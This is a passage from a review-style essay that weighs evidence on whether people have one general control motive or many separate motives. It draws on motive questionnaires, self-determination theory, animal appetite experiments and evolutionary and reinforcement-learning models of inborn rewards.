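Schönbrodt and Gerstenberg used this method to build the Unified Motive Scales, in three studies with 1,685 people. In the largest, 1,030 volunteers answered 217 questions, some new and some from existing questionnaires. The researchers grouped questions with similar content and found five factors. Four were motives to seek power, achievement, affiliation, and intimacy (closeness to a few people). The fifth combined fears from every area, such as fear of failure, rejection, and losing control.

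The study reports no general factor above the four kinds of seeking. Power and achievement correlated at 0.47, and many psychologists group the two under "agency", which covers self-assertion and self-expansion. This correlation is the closest the study comes to evidence of a general control motive, but the two share only about 22 per cent of their variation.

The finished scales have low correlations with each other partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. To enter a scale, a question generally had to correlate at 0.40 or more with its own factor and below 0.25 with the others. The researchers relaxed the 0.25 limit for the two pairs they expected to go together, power with achievement and affiliation with intimacy. The four factors appeared before this selection, so the selection doesn't explain why there were four, but it makes them look more separate than they might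 otherwise.

The fears were more unified. People who feared losing control also tended to fear failure and rejection, though the common factor didn't fully account for any of these fears. In a later sample, the fear scale correlated at 0.62 with neuroticism, a general tendency to feel anxious and upset. General anxiety could raise several separate fears at once, so the common factor need not be a single motive.

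A broader questionnaire, the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, is based on problems that human ancestors probably faced. It has 11 scales in seven domains: self-protection, avoiding disease, affiliation, status, finding a partner, keeping a partner and caring for family. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 15,915 people in 42 countries. The researchers took the division into scales from earlier research and didn't test it again in each country. The data show that people in many cultures can answer the questions, but not that their motives divide up in the same way.

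The inventory's closest scale to power is status, which includes the item "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position". But Winter's definition of the power motive deliberately excludes rank. The inventory also has no scale for influencing people or having choices, so it could not have been used to detect a motive connecting the two.

Robert Aunger and others tested a longer list of 15 evolved motives, including hunger, disgust, curiosity, play, hoarding and status, and recovered 14 of them from the answers of 500 people. This is reasonable evidence that people's wishes differ along many dimensions. But their list also has no separate motive for power or control. Someone who believes in a control motive could say that it underlies status and hoarding, and would expect hunger and disgust to be separate anyway.

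*COVID-19 symptoms and compliance* provides weak evidence of something more general. The study used a Chinese version of the inventory with one question for each of 11 motives. The answers had an alpha of 0.745, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2 between pairs of motives. People who cared more about status therefore tended to care slightly more about family and avoiding disease. This may only mean that some people choose high numbers on any scale. Even if it reflects a real trait, that trait includes family care and fear of germs, so it sounds more like being strongly motivated in general than like wanting control.

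None of this work provides good evidence for or against a general control factor, because no study included a full set of questions about influence, choice, money and freedom from interference.

### Why factors can't count motives

Factor analysis can only find dimensions that are present in the answers. A researcher who asks twenty questions about status and one about money will probably find a status factor and no money factor. Better questionnaires could fix this. A deeper problem is that factors describe how people differ from each other, while a theory of motives describes what happens within each person.

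Imagine three workers who each have a single control motive of exactly the same strength. They disagree only about how to get control. Ann thinks that managers have the most, Ben trusts money, and Carla wants to choose her own tasks. Suppose each has ten units of desire to divide among the three:

| | Rank | Money | Free choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Carla | 2 | 2 | 6 |

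All three workers want the same thing, yet across them the wishes for any two of rank, money and free choice correlate at −0.5. A psychologist who saw only these correlations would conclude that the three wishes come from separate motives, and might even think that the motives conflict.

It is just as easy to mistake separate drives for a single motive, because separate drives can share a cause. Running, for example, makes people both hungry and thirsty. If some people had more energy for everything, a general factor would appear in measures of different drives even if there were no general control motive.

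A defender of the single control motive can therefore reply that everybody shares the motive but people differ in its strength or in the means they favour. If people differed only in strength, their wishes for rank, money and choice would all correlate almost perfectly, apart from measurement error, and the modest correlations in the data count against that. But if people also favour different means, the correlations could take almost any value, including the 0.47 between power and achievement.

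The reply saves the theory but makes it very hard to test with questionnaires alone. Researchers would also have to measure people's beliefs about the means to control. If people want high positions largely for the autonomy they bring, as Lammers and others found, workers who think that managers have little freedom should have little interest in promotion. If a single motive underlies the wishes for rank, money and free choice, those wishes should rise and fall together once researchers account for such beliefs. Separate drives would predict this pattern only if something else, such as energy, raised them all.

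Following the same people over time would also help. The international data from Pick and colleagues give a crude idea of what this might show, because one wave was collected before the COVID-19 pandemic and the other during it. Average concern about disease rose from 4.02 to 4.61 on a seven-point scale, while concern about status hardly changed, from 4.60 to 4.56. Separate drives should show this pattern when an event triggers only one of them. However, the two waves included different people and partly different countries, and few defenders of a control motive would expect it to cover both status and fear of infection.

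A diary study could make a more useful comparison. Every evening, workers could report how free they had been to do their jobs in their own way, and how much they now wanted to lead a team, earn more or choose their own tasks. If one motive lay behind all three wishes, a day of interference from the boss should strengthen all of them in the same person. If each wish had its own drive, such a day should mainly strengthen the wish to choose tasks. Researchers could then check each worker separately, since the wishes might be closely connected in some people but not in others.

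## What does self-determination theory show about control and power?

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory is about what people need, whereas the questionnaires and stories in the last section measure what people want. "Need" here has a narrow meaning, which Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) call a psychological nutrient.

Self-determination theory lists three basic psychological needs, and power over others is not one of them. *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being* (Martela and Sheldon, 2019) defines autonomy as a sense of volition and of owning one's behaviour, competence as a sense of mastery and effectiveness, and relatedness as a sense of being in mutually caring relationships.

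### Why power is left out and control is split in two

Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, count something as a need if people do well when they have it and badly when they lack it. By this standard, they reject much of an earlier list of needs by the psychologist Henry Murray, which included dominance and acquisitiveness. They argue that many people are healthy without much power or wealth. But nobody, they say, develops well unless all three of the theory's needs are met, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another.

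These needs also differ from drives. A hungry person looks for food, eats and stops, but people can satisfy these needs without trying to. In Deci and Ryan's example, a man plays the piano in the evening because he likes the music, not because he wants to feel competent or autonomous. He wouldn't enjoy it, though, if somebody forced him to play or if the piece were too hard for him. Hunger also makes people search harder for food, whereas people who lack autonomy may stop trying to get it.

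Competence is the need closest to control as defined in the first section, and Deci and Ryan trace it to White's idea of effectance. Autonomy is further from control, as the experiments that led to the theory show. In the early 1970s, Deci found that paying people to do something they already enjoyed left them less interested in it afterwards. Deci and colleagues later analyzed 128 studies and found the same effect for tangible rewards that depended on the task, although other researchers disputed this finding.

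An offer of payment doesn't take away any options, so a loss of independence can't easily explain this effect. Deci and Ryan propose that paid people came to feel that the money was making them act. This is why autonomy, in their sense, depends on endorsing one's actions rather than on independence. Even a patient who leaves every decision to her doctor can be autonomous if she endorses doing so. A boy who does the opposite of whatever his father says is not autonomous, because his father's wishes still determine what he does.

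Other experiments suggest that autonomy and competence are different. Praise generally made people more interested in a task, presumably because it made them feel competent, but only if they felt responsible for doing well and didn't feel controlled by the praise. In a 1996 experiment by Johnmarshall Reeve and Deci, people who competed at puzzles under pressure to win lost more interest than people who competed without that pressure, and a lower sense of autonomy helped explain the difference.

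Someone who believes in a single control motive could accept all of this. People may enjoy the feeling that "I did that", and they don't get it if they fail or if someone forced them to act. Competence and autonomy would then be two conditions for the same experience. The experiments show that both conditions matter for enjoyment, but they don't show that people seek them separately.

### Ten candidates in people's best moments

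Kennon Sheldon, Andrew Elliot, Youngmee Kim and Tim Kasser tested the list of needs in 2001 by comparing it with seven other candidates: self-esteem, security, pleasure, physical health, meaning, popularity or influence, and money or luxury. Students described the most satisfying event of a recent period. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how well three statements for each candidate described what they had felt during the event. The first study had 322 participants.

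Autonomy, competence, relatedness and self-esteem were consistently the top four in both American and South Korean samples, although the Americans rated self-esteem highest and the South Koreans rated relatedness highest. Popularity or influence ranked near the bottom, as did money or luxury. Another study, this time of unsatisfying events, had broadly similar results.

*Morality as a Basic Psychological Need* (Prentice, Jayawickreme and colleagues, 2019) used the same method to test whether people need to feel that they are good. Two of its samples, 117 online workers and 72 students, rated all ten original candidates as well as morality. The table gives the average ratings for the most satisfying event of the past three months or, for students, the current semester.

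| Candidate need | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 4.00 | 4.03 |
| Competence | 3.98 | 3.66 |
| Autonomy | 3.79 | 3.94 |
| Morality | 3.73 | 3.75 |
| Relatedness | 3.46 | 3.77 |
| Meaning | 3.42 | 3.56 |
| Pleasure | 3.32 | 3.58 |
| Security | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Physical health | 3.02 | 3.48 |
| Power (popularity or influence) | 2.97 | 3.08 |
| Money or luxury | 2.69 | 2.70 |

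Power again came second to last, at least about two thirds of a point below morality. But when online workers in the same study described an occasion when they had been at their best, they rated power at about 3.5, almost the same as relatedness (3.6), which the theory counts as a need. The gap was larger among students, who rated power at 3.6 and relatedness at 4.0.

Prentice and colleagues also measured how closely ratings of each candidate need followed the pattern expected of a need, high in good events and low in bad ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, power scored 0.84 among workers and 0.81 among students. Autonomy scored 0.87 and 0.83, and money about 0.6. Although people felt less power than autonomy in their best moments, the two feelings followed the expected pattern about equally closely.

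The method is also better at ruling out candidate needs than at showing that there are exactly three. Self-esteem and morality did as well as the theory's three needs, and Prentice and colleagues conclude that morality may belong on the list. Self-esteem might be a result of meeting the other needs, but the ratings can't show that.

Neither study is strong evidence that people don't want power. Students have few opportunities to gain influence or wealth in one semester, and some people may not like to admit that they enjoyed an event because it made them powerful. More importantly, what people feel during a satisfying event is a poor guide to what they work for. An ambitious politician might spend ten years trying to become a minister and still name his daughter's wedding as the most satisfying event of the year.

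### People who aim at wealth and fame

Research on life goals addresses more directly what people pursue. In *Levels of Analysis, Regnant Causes of Behavior and Well-Being*, Deci and Ryan (2011) review studies that followed work by Tim Kasser and Ryan in the 1990s. Participants rated the importance of six goals. Wealth, fame and an attractive appearance formed one factor, which the researchers called extrinsic. Personal growth, close relationships and helping the community formed another, called intrinsic. Later research found a similar division in 15 cultures.

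People who put more weight on the extrinsic goals had less vitality and more depression, anxiety and physical symptoms. Pursuing money may make people unhappy, perhaps by keeping them at work and away from their families, or unhappy people may pursue money because they hope it will help.

A study by Christopher Niemiec, Ryan and Deci is more informative because it followed people for a year. Those who made progress towards intrinsic goals became happier and psychologically healthier. Those who made progress towards extrinsic goals did not, and showed more signs of distress. Changes in how well their three needs were met helped explain both results. People seem able to achieve what they want without being better off, though the researchers did not randomly assign who succeeded.

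None of the six goals is power over others, so these studies support Ryan and Deci's grouping of power with wealth and fame only by analogy. It is unclear why wealth, fame and good looks go together. Deci and Ryan regard all three as outward signs of worth that appeal to insecure people. A defender of a control motive could point out that all three help a person influence others. As the example of the imaginary workers in the last section showed, finding a factor doesn't show which explanation is right.

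### Are the three needs really distinct?

People who report that one need is satisfied usually report the same of the others, even though many people should have plenty of one and little of another if the needs are distinct. In the first study by Prentice and colleagues, which covered the three needs, self-esteem, security and morality, the average correlation between these six was 0.73 among online workers and 0.62 among students. These figures are probably too high for people in general, because the researchers selected participants with very high, middling or very low scores for moral character, and choosing people from the extremes tends to inflate correlations.

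Recent studies often treat the three needs as signs of one underlying quantity. *Parental autonomy support and future education planning* (2026), a study of Chinese school students, does so in its statistical model, and *Blood donation and subjective wellbeing* (2026) averages the three scores into a single index. Researchers combine the needs partly for convenience, but in some data doing so loses little information.

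*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Learning Engagement Among Medical Undergraduates* (2026) used a Chinese questionnaire with 21 questions. Cronbach's alpha was 0.923 for the whole questionnaire, and 0.763 for autonomy, 0.781 for competence and 0.833 for relatedness. Alpha rises with the number of questions, so these figures are not directly comparable. If the answers to each question vary about equally, the average correlation between two questions is:

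alpha / [*k* − alpha × (*k* − 1)]

where *k* is the number of questions. For the whole questionnaire, this gives 0.923 / (21 − 0.923 × 20), or about 0.36. For the separate needs, which in the standard version have seven, six and eight questions, it gives 0.32, 0.37 and 0.38. A question about autonomy was therefore about as closely related to a question about friendship as to another question about autonomy. Among these students, the questionnaire hardly distinguished the three needs at all.

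Other data do separate them. *The relationship between physical exercise and suicidal ideation in college students* (2025) cites a survey of 291 university students in which answers to nine questions formed three factors. In 2018, István Tóth-Király and others fitted a bifactor model to answers from Hungarian adults, in which each answer depends partly on a general factor for how well a person's needs are met overall and partly on a factor specific to one need. The model described the answers better than the specific factors did alone.

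Fitting such models rarely settles how many needs there are. *Relational needs satisfaction scale* (2025), a Bosnian study, tested models of five needs within relationships. A single factor fitted badly, while five related factors, five factors under one broader factor, and a bifactor model fitted about equally well, so the results don't show whether there is a general factor. One of the five needs was "having an impact" on the other person, which the study places under relatedness. Winter's scoring system would count a story about having such an impact as a sign of the power motive.

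Even a strong general factor of need satisfaction would not be evidence for one control motive. It would include relatedness, which has little to do with control, and it would describe what people have, not what they want. Separate needs, like separate drives, can share a cause. For example, a good job can provide freedom, mastery and friends at once. A cheerful mood could also lead people to rate everything highly.

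It would be more informative to test whether satisfying one need makes up for lacking another. Sheldon and Gunz found that people who lacked one experience wanted that experience in particular, which is some evidence that it doesn't, at least in terms of what people want.

### Needing and wanting

The main objection to using self-determination theory here is that what people pursue can differ from what improves their well-being. Most people, for example, enjoy far more salt than is good for them. People might also have a powerful motive for control over others that does nothing for their well-being. If so, Deci and Ryan could be right about every need, and their theory would still be little help in working out how many motives people have.

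Schüler, Baumann and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit motives and basic psychological needs*, compare the theory with the research on implicit motives described in the last section. The two traditions largely agree on two themes, since the achievement motive resembles the need for competence and the affiliation motive resembles the need for relatedness. They disagree on the third, which is power for motive researchers and autonomy for Deci and Ryan. Schüler and colleagues describe the power motive as concerning power over others, and autonomy as something like power over oneself.

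Sheldon and Julia Schüler tried to join the two approaches in 2011 by treating motives and needs as different stages of one process. A motive makes a person seek a certain experience. If she gets it, it satisfies a need and she feels well. People with different motives can still share the same need. For example, a woman who cares only about her career may seek no company and still be worse off without it.

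In four studies, Sheldon and Schüler found that people with a stronger wish for company felt more connected to others. People who said they wanted achievement also felt more competent, but those who only wrote stories about achievement did not. People who felt competent and connected to others were in better moods, whether or not they had strong motives for achievement or affiliation. This supports a distinction between wanting something and needing it, but the studies covered only achievement and affiliation, the two themes on which the traditions already agreed. They did not test whether people who want power get it, or whether having it makes them feel well.

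Later work suggests that people differ in how much they benefit from autonomy. Schüler and others measured an "autonomy motive" from people's stories and found that students with a stronger motive benefited more from having their need for autonomy met. In an experiment by Vera Sieber and others, students read descriptions of different teaching styles while the researchers measured an enzyme in their saliva that rises with stress. Students with a strong autonomy motive had lower levels when the teacher supported their autonomy than when the teacher was controlling, while students with a weak motive showed the opposite pattern. Reading about a teacher is very different from having one, but the result poses a problem for a theory in which everyone needs autonomy.

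Schüler and colleagues also suggest that researchers should consider whether power is a basic need after all. People with a strong power motive often express it in apparently healthy ways, such as volunteering, helping others or bringing up children. To count as a basic need, power would have to improve people's lives in general, and lacking it would have to harm them. The ratings that Prentice and colleagues collected slightly support this, since people felt more powerful in good events than in bad ones. But a father who teaches his son to swim has influence, competence and a close relationship at the same time, and any of the three could explain why he remembers the day fondly.

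### Power as a substitute

In reply to the objection, Deci and Ryan accept that people pursue things they don't need, and explain some of these pursuits as substitutes for what they do need. A lonely man who can't find company may become attached to a character in a television series. This is pleasant and may be the best he can do, but it doesn't meet his need for relatedness. They explain the wish for wealth and fame in a similar way, and in 2000 they applied the same reasoning to control. They expect an unusually strong desire to be in control of a situation to come from past frustration of autonomy or competence, just as an unusually strong desire for food may come from past hunger.

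The evidence is mostly about money. Deci and Ryan cite a 1995 study in which teenagers with less supportive mothers cared more about becoming rich relative to intrinsic goals. A 2000 study found that high school students who thought their parents gave them little autonomy also put more weight on extrinsic goals. Both results fit the theory, but poverty could produce the first, since poor parents may have less time for their children and their children have good reason to want money. The second relies on the teenagers' own view of their parents, and those who want to be rich may think they get less autonomy because they argue with their parents more.

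Another danger is that the reply could explain anything. Self-determination theorists can say that a powerful woman is content because her position meets her needs for competence and autonomy, or, if she is miserable and wants more power, that power is only a substitute. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how well people's needs are met before they seek power and again after they get it.

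The substitute theory and the theory of a single control motive both predict that people who lack autonomy will want power, as participants deprived of choice did in the *Power and Choice* experiments. But on Deci and Ryan's account, a substitute can make up for any unmet need, so a person who has plenty of freedom and skill but no friends might also seek wealth, fame or power. A single control motive would give her no reason to, unless she thought power would bring her friends. The theories also predict different results when someone gains power. If power and autonomy satisfy one motive, she should feel satisfied and want autonomy less, whereas if power is only a substitute, it should please her for a while but leave the original need unmet.

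## Why would natural selection build separate appetites?

It is much easier to test whether sugar can make up for a lack of salt than whether power can make up for a lack of autonomy. Experimenters can remove one nutrient from an animal's diet, then offer the animal several foods and see what it eats. They have found appetites in the strict sense, which are drives for one kind of thing that the body or the lineage needs. They have also found needs that animals meet without a special appetite. Both findings bear on control, because people might have evolved a drive for control or might instead learn what control is good for.

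### Salt, vitamins and protein

Healthy mice like slightly salty water, up to about 6 grams of salt a litre, and avoid water with more than about 17 grams. Mice that are short of sodium prefer the saltier water. *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons that regulate internal‐state‐dependent taste modification in mice*, a review, traces this change to two groups of neurons, one that makes sodium more attractive and one that makes strong salt less unpleasant.

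Animals don't have to learn that salt will help them. In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that whenever a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea in their mouths. The rats disliked it and turned away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium. The drive was inborn, but the rats used what they had learned about the lever to seek salt.

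Part of the brain's machinery for salt appetite is quite specific. When the body is short of sodium, it makes more aldosterone, a hormone that increases the appetite for salt. Gasparini, Peltekian and colleagues (2024) showed in *Aldosterone-induced salt appetite requires HSD2 neurons* that this effect depends, in mice, on a small group of brainstem cells. They found the same type of cell in the human brain, but that doesn't show these cells make people crave salt.

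Other parts of the machinery for salt appetite also serve thirst. *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure* describes a second hormone, angiotensin II, which rises to similar levels whether a mouse is short of water, salt or both. Injecting it into the brain makes animals take in more water and more salt. In 2017 Takashi Matsuda and others found that one small region of the mouse brain has separate neurons for water and for salt, and that other signals suppress whichever appetite the animal doesn't need. A researcher who had measured only the hormone, or only the activity of the whole region, could easily have mistaken thirst and salt appetite for a single drive. Researchers who study choice and influence in the brain could make the same kind of mistake.

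Rats manage their need for thiamine (vitamin B1) differently. In the 1960s Paul Rozin and Willard Rodgers found that rats made ill by a diet without thiamine eagerly ate any new food, even when it lacked the vitamin and the researchers had added thiamine to the old food. Rozin showed that the rats had come to dislike the old food, much as if it had poisoned them, and went on avoiding it after they recovered. They also tended to try new foods one at a time, which makes it easier to learn which one helps.

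The rats therefore had a more general way of learning from illness, which could also work for other vitamins, rather than an appetite for thiamine itself. Even this learning is partly specialised. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a noise played. Rats that later felt ill avoided the flavour but not the lights and noise, while rats that received electric shocks did the reverse.

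Animals can have a separate appetite for protein. Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer studied locusts that could choose between two foods, one with too much protein and the other with too much carbohydrate. The locusts mixed the foods in proportions that kept their intake of each nutrient roughly constant, whatever the foods' exact composition. If they had regulated only the total amount they ate, their protein intake would have varied with the foods available.

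Something similar happens in people, though less precisely. In 2011 Alison Gosby, Simpson, Raubenheimer and others gave 22 lean volunteers three menus for four days each. The menus were made to seem alike but contained 10, 15 or 25 per cent protein. On the 10 per cent menu, volunteers took in about 12 per cent more energy than on the 15 per cent menu. They would have needed 50 per cent more to get the same amount of protein. Hunger for protein may have made them eat more, but other limits on appetite evidently stopped them well before they made up the difference.

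Researchers have begun to identify the signals involved. When a mouse eats too little protein, its liver releases a hormone called FGF21. Cristal Hill, Christopher Morrison and others reported in 2019 that mice on a low-protein diet shifted towards protein when they had a choice, but mice whose brains could not respond to the hormone did not.

Animals probably evolved a separate appetite for salt but not for thiamine because they can taste salt and many plants contain very little of it. Thiamine is hard to taste but occurs in many foods, so a rat that abandons a bad diet and tries others will usually find some. This suggests that natural selection doesn't produce a separate drive for every important need, since general learning may meet some needs well enough.

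### Why animals don't simply aim at offspring

Salt and protein both helped our ancestors leave descendants. Biologists call this success fitness, meaning the average number of offspring that animals of a given design leave. In principle, animals could have had fitness as their only goal and worked out that salt, protein and mates were means to it.

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues that a mind whose only rule is to raise as many offspring as possible could not exist, and compares it to a chess program whose only rule is "win". But in 2017 the program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess given only the rules and the result of each game. It played tens of millions of games against itself and received the result of every one, whereas an animal lives once and dies before the number of its descendants is known.

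Human behaviour also suggests that people don't have fitness as a goal. Symons describes reports about the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently begun to use tobacco and cannabis. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back, to get a supply that lasted 12 hours. Men who smoked heavily gave up chances to earn food and goods, even though wealthier men were more likely to find wives. Symons adds that most people in industrial societies deliberately have far fewer children than they could.

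In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) give three reasons why a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have guided our ancestors' behaviour well enough.

First, what counts as success differs from one problem to another. A good food is nourishing, a good mate is fertile and not a close relative, and a good way to avoid infection may be to stay away from anything that smells rotten. An animal can't learn one of these standards and apply it to the others. If a woman learned that sex with her brother was a mistake and concluded that she should avoid him altogether, she would make another mistake by failing to help him when he needed it.

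Second, no animal lives long enough to observe how its choices affect fitness. Cosmides and Tooby illustrate this with the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule for helping relatives. Selection favours helping when

cost to the helper < relatedness × benefit to the relative

with costs and benefits both measured in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. Suppose helping her brother would cost a woman 3 units and bring him 4. She should refuse, because 3 is more than half of 4. But selection would favour a brother who urges her to help, because the benefit of 4 is more than half of her cost of 3. It would also favour a mother who urges her to help, because the mother is equally related to both children and 4 is more than 3. The woman can't see the correct answer in the situation, and the people most likely to advise her have an interest in misleading her.

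Third, a mind with no built-in guidance would have too many possibilities to consider. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans. This reason looks weaker than it did in 1994, because general learning methods have since mastered games with far too many positions to check one by one. But those programs still needed a goal, so their success doesn't show that a general method could work out from experience alone which goals are worth pursuing.

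Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) argue in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* that an animal can learn facts by observing the world but can't observe what is valuable in the same way. A mother, a predator and a parasite may all perceive the same infant accurately, yet one wants to feed it, another to eat it and the third to live on it. This difference must come from the animals themselves, so each kind of animal needs at least some inborn values, from which it can learn others.

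Cosmides and Tooby make a stronger case for many goals than for many separate learning systems. One general learner could pursue food, sex and safety if each was rewarding and the brain could recognise it. They accept that some mechanisms may be general, but argue that these could have evolved only alongside specialised ones.

The argument also counts against the idea that control is the only goal. An animal with perfect control over whether it eats a fruit or a poisonous berry still needs a reason to eat the fruit. But these arguments don't rule out a control motive that works alongside hunger, thirst and other drives.

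Tooby and colleagues would add a value to the list of inborn values only when animals could not have derived it from those already listed. Walking, for example, doesn't need its own motive, because people walk to get to things they want. But they do need some way to weigh effort, since the same person may walk ten feet for a reward but not ten miles. Food and sex need separate values because no common standard would produce good choices about both. Researchers can't apply this test using questionnaires on evolved social motives, since people may report a strong desire whether they derived it or were born with it.

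### When a taste beats a belief

Even an animal that could understand how its actions affect its offspring might do better with separate tastes. For example, an animal choosing between two foods at every meal might pick the more nourishing one 6 times in 10 by relying on its beliefs about nutrition, but 8 times in 10 by following an evolved taste for sweetness. Over 1,000 meals, following the taste would get it the better food 200 more times.

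If an animal's taste and beliefs go wrong independently, its taste is right in about 73 per cent of the cases where they disagree. The animal should therefore always follow its taste in these cases, rather than weigh both, unless it has some sign that a particular belief is unusually reliable.

If the local plants then change so that the taste is right only 4 times in 10, while the beliefs are still right 6 times in 10, the beliefs will be right in about 69 per cent of disagreements. But sweet food will be as attractive as ever, and an animal that keeps following its taste will make 200 more mistakes in 1,000 meals than one that follows its beliefs. With these figures, selection would favour the taste over the long run only if the old conditions held more than half the time.

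Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, turn this reasoning into a mathematical model. An animal can accept an option, such as eating some food, or reject it. Its chance of success, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce, is *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. The animal has only imperfect evidence about both chances, and it turns all its evidence into estimates by the same rule, even if some of the evidence is worthless. Success has a value of 1 to the animal. Eating may also have a value of its own, *y*, which can evolve. The animal eats if

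*y* + estimated *p* − estimated *q* > 0

If the animal judged every chance correctly, the best value of *y* would be zero. It would eat because it understood that eating helped, and any extra liking for food would only lead it astray. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that in general the best *y* satisfies

average of (*p* − *q*) when (estimated *p* − estimated *q*) = −*y* is 0

An animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are really equally good on average. A taste for eating prevents mistakes the animal would otherwise make in close decisions.

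In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The true value of *q* is always one third, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The best value of *y* is then one third. Working through the example gives a success rate of 50 per cent for an animal with no taste for eating, 52.5 per cent for one with the best taste, and 55.6 per cent for one that knows both chances. The best taste therefore makes up for a little under half of the success lost by not knowing *q*.

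The reward for an action therefore depends on how animals misjudge it as well as on how much it matters. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that courtship needs no reward of its own if an animal enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it. They explain some fears in a similar way. Suppose a swamp full of venomous snakes kills one visitor in 1,000 and leaves the rest unharmed, while a poisonous mushroom kills two people in 1,000 and makes the others ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but people who survive it learn to avoid it. A man who survives the swamp learns nothing and may keep going back, and the chance that he dies within 1,000 visits is about 63 per cent. An inborn fear of snakes would therefore save more lives than an inborn fear of mushrooms.

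Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can change an animal's tastes more easily than its beliefs, since a mutation is much more likely to make an animal like carrots a little more than to give it an understanding of vitamin A. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, an SFU seminar abstract, describes a division of labour in which evolution has made food desirable and each animal has to learn where to find it. Another reason, which the economist Arthur Robson gave in 2001, is that an animal that cared only about descendants would have very few cases to learn from, whereas one that enjoys certain nutrients can learn from every meal.

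These models explain why many things are rewarding in themselves, but they assume that selection can adjust each taste without changing the others. They also show what selection would favour in simplified conditions, not how our ancestors evolved. Samuelson and Swinkels' model would allow a taste for control, as it allows a taste for food, if animals underrated control in close decisions.

### Searching for the best rewards

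*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) searched directly for the best rewards. The researchers simulated agents that learned by reinforcement, which means repeating actions that had led to reward. An agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate in its life, but the researchers could also reward it for other things. They tried 54,000 sets of rewards and recorded which gave the highest average fitness.

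The agents lived in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. The boxes' positions varied between lives but stayed the same within each life. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box, while the box was half-open. In one version, closed boxes held food for the agent's whole life of 10,000 steps. In another, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

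The table shows the most successful rewards for an agent that had not just eaten.

| State of the two boxes | Food throughout life | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| One half-open, the other open | +0.2 | −0.01 |
| One half-open, the other closed | +0.1 | −0.01 |
| Both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| One open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Eating brought a reward of between 0.3 and 0.7. In the first version, the agents also got a positive reward for opening a box, even though opening one did nothing for their fitness unless they then ate. In the second version, opening a box only reduced the penalty for being hungry. This still led the agents to practise opening boxes before there was any food, because they learned to prefer whichever action had the better result.

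Singh and colleagues expected the value of such play to be more striking in the second version. Play did prepare the agents for the arrival of food, but the advantage of a half-open box over the other hungry states was only 0.04, compared with at least 0.11 in the first version. The exact figures don't mean much because the researchers tried only certain values for each reward.

Agents with the best rewards ate more than agents rewarded only for eating. They learned to run back and forth between the boxes, while the others mostly waited beside one box for it to close. With unlimited time and suitable learning rules, an agent could have discovered the best behaviour from the reward for eating alone. The extra reward helped because the agents' lives were short. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels' conclusion that inborn tastes make up for what an animal fails to work out.

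The rewards in the search could depend only on hunger and on whether the boxes were open, closed or half-open. None of the 54,000 sets included a reward for control in general, so the search could not have found one. Its result is therefore not evidence that selection favours many narrow drives over a general taste for control.

In a second experiment, the researchers did include a general reward. An agent lived in a small grid with three corridors and had to find a worm at the end of one of them. After it ate the worm, another appeared in one of the other two corridors, where the agent could not see it from a distance. The agent could get one reward for eating and another for doing something it had not done recently in the same situation.

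| Agent's reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None, so it acted at random | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Eating and doing what it had not done recently | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did so badly because it acted as if its current surroundings contained all the relevant information. It predicted food where it had found some before, and got stuck. A reward for variety kept it moving from one corridor to the next. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally that well-chosen internal rewards can improve the performance of agents with limited abilities.

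The successful reward would have encouraged the agent to explore any grid, with or without worms. So selection can favour a broad motive alongside a narrow one, at least in a simulation. This motive resembles curiosity more than a wish for control, since the agent gained nothing from being able to decide what happened. To test for a control motive, researchers could add a reward for empowerment to the search and see whether the most successful agents had it, preferably in worlds where the useful objects changed between generations.

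### What changing environments favour

Specialised drives work best when the same problems recur for many generations. Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald, in *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* (2005), agree that people have many specialised ways of learning, but argue that general learning and intelligence evolved as well. These general abilities let people reach evolved goals by using new and accidental connections in their surroundings. A hungry person who notices that birds gather over a shoal of fish can use the birds to find food, even if none of her ancestors did.

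The philosopher Kim Sterelny made a related argument in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). People have repeatedly changed their own surroundings through tools, cooking and ways of living together, and each generation has passed these changes to the next. Detailed inborn knowledge may soon go out of date under such conditions, so Sterelny emphasised flexible learning, helped by adults who arrange the world so that children can learn from it.

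Cosmides and Tooby reply that selection can't favour a mechanism for solving problems that nobody has yet faced. This is true of any particular problem, but it is a weaker argument against flexibility in general. If our ancestors often met new foods, rivals and tools, novelty was itself a recurring problem, and selection could have favoured better ways of dealing with it.

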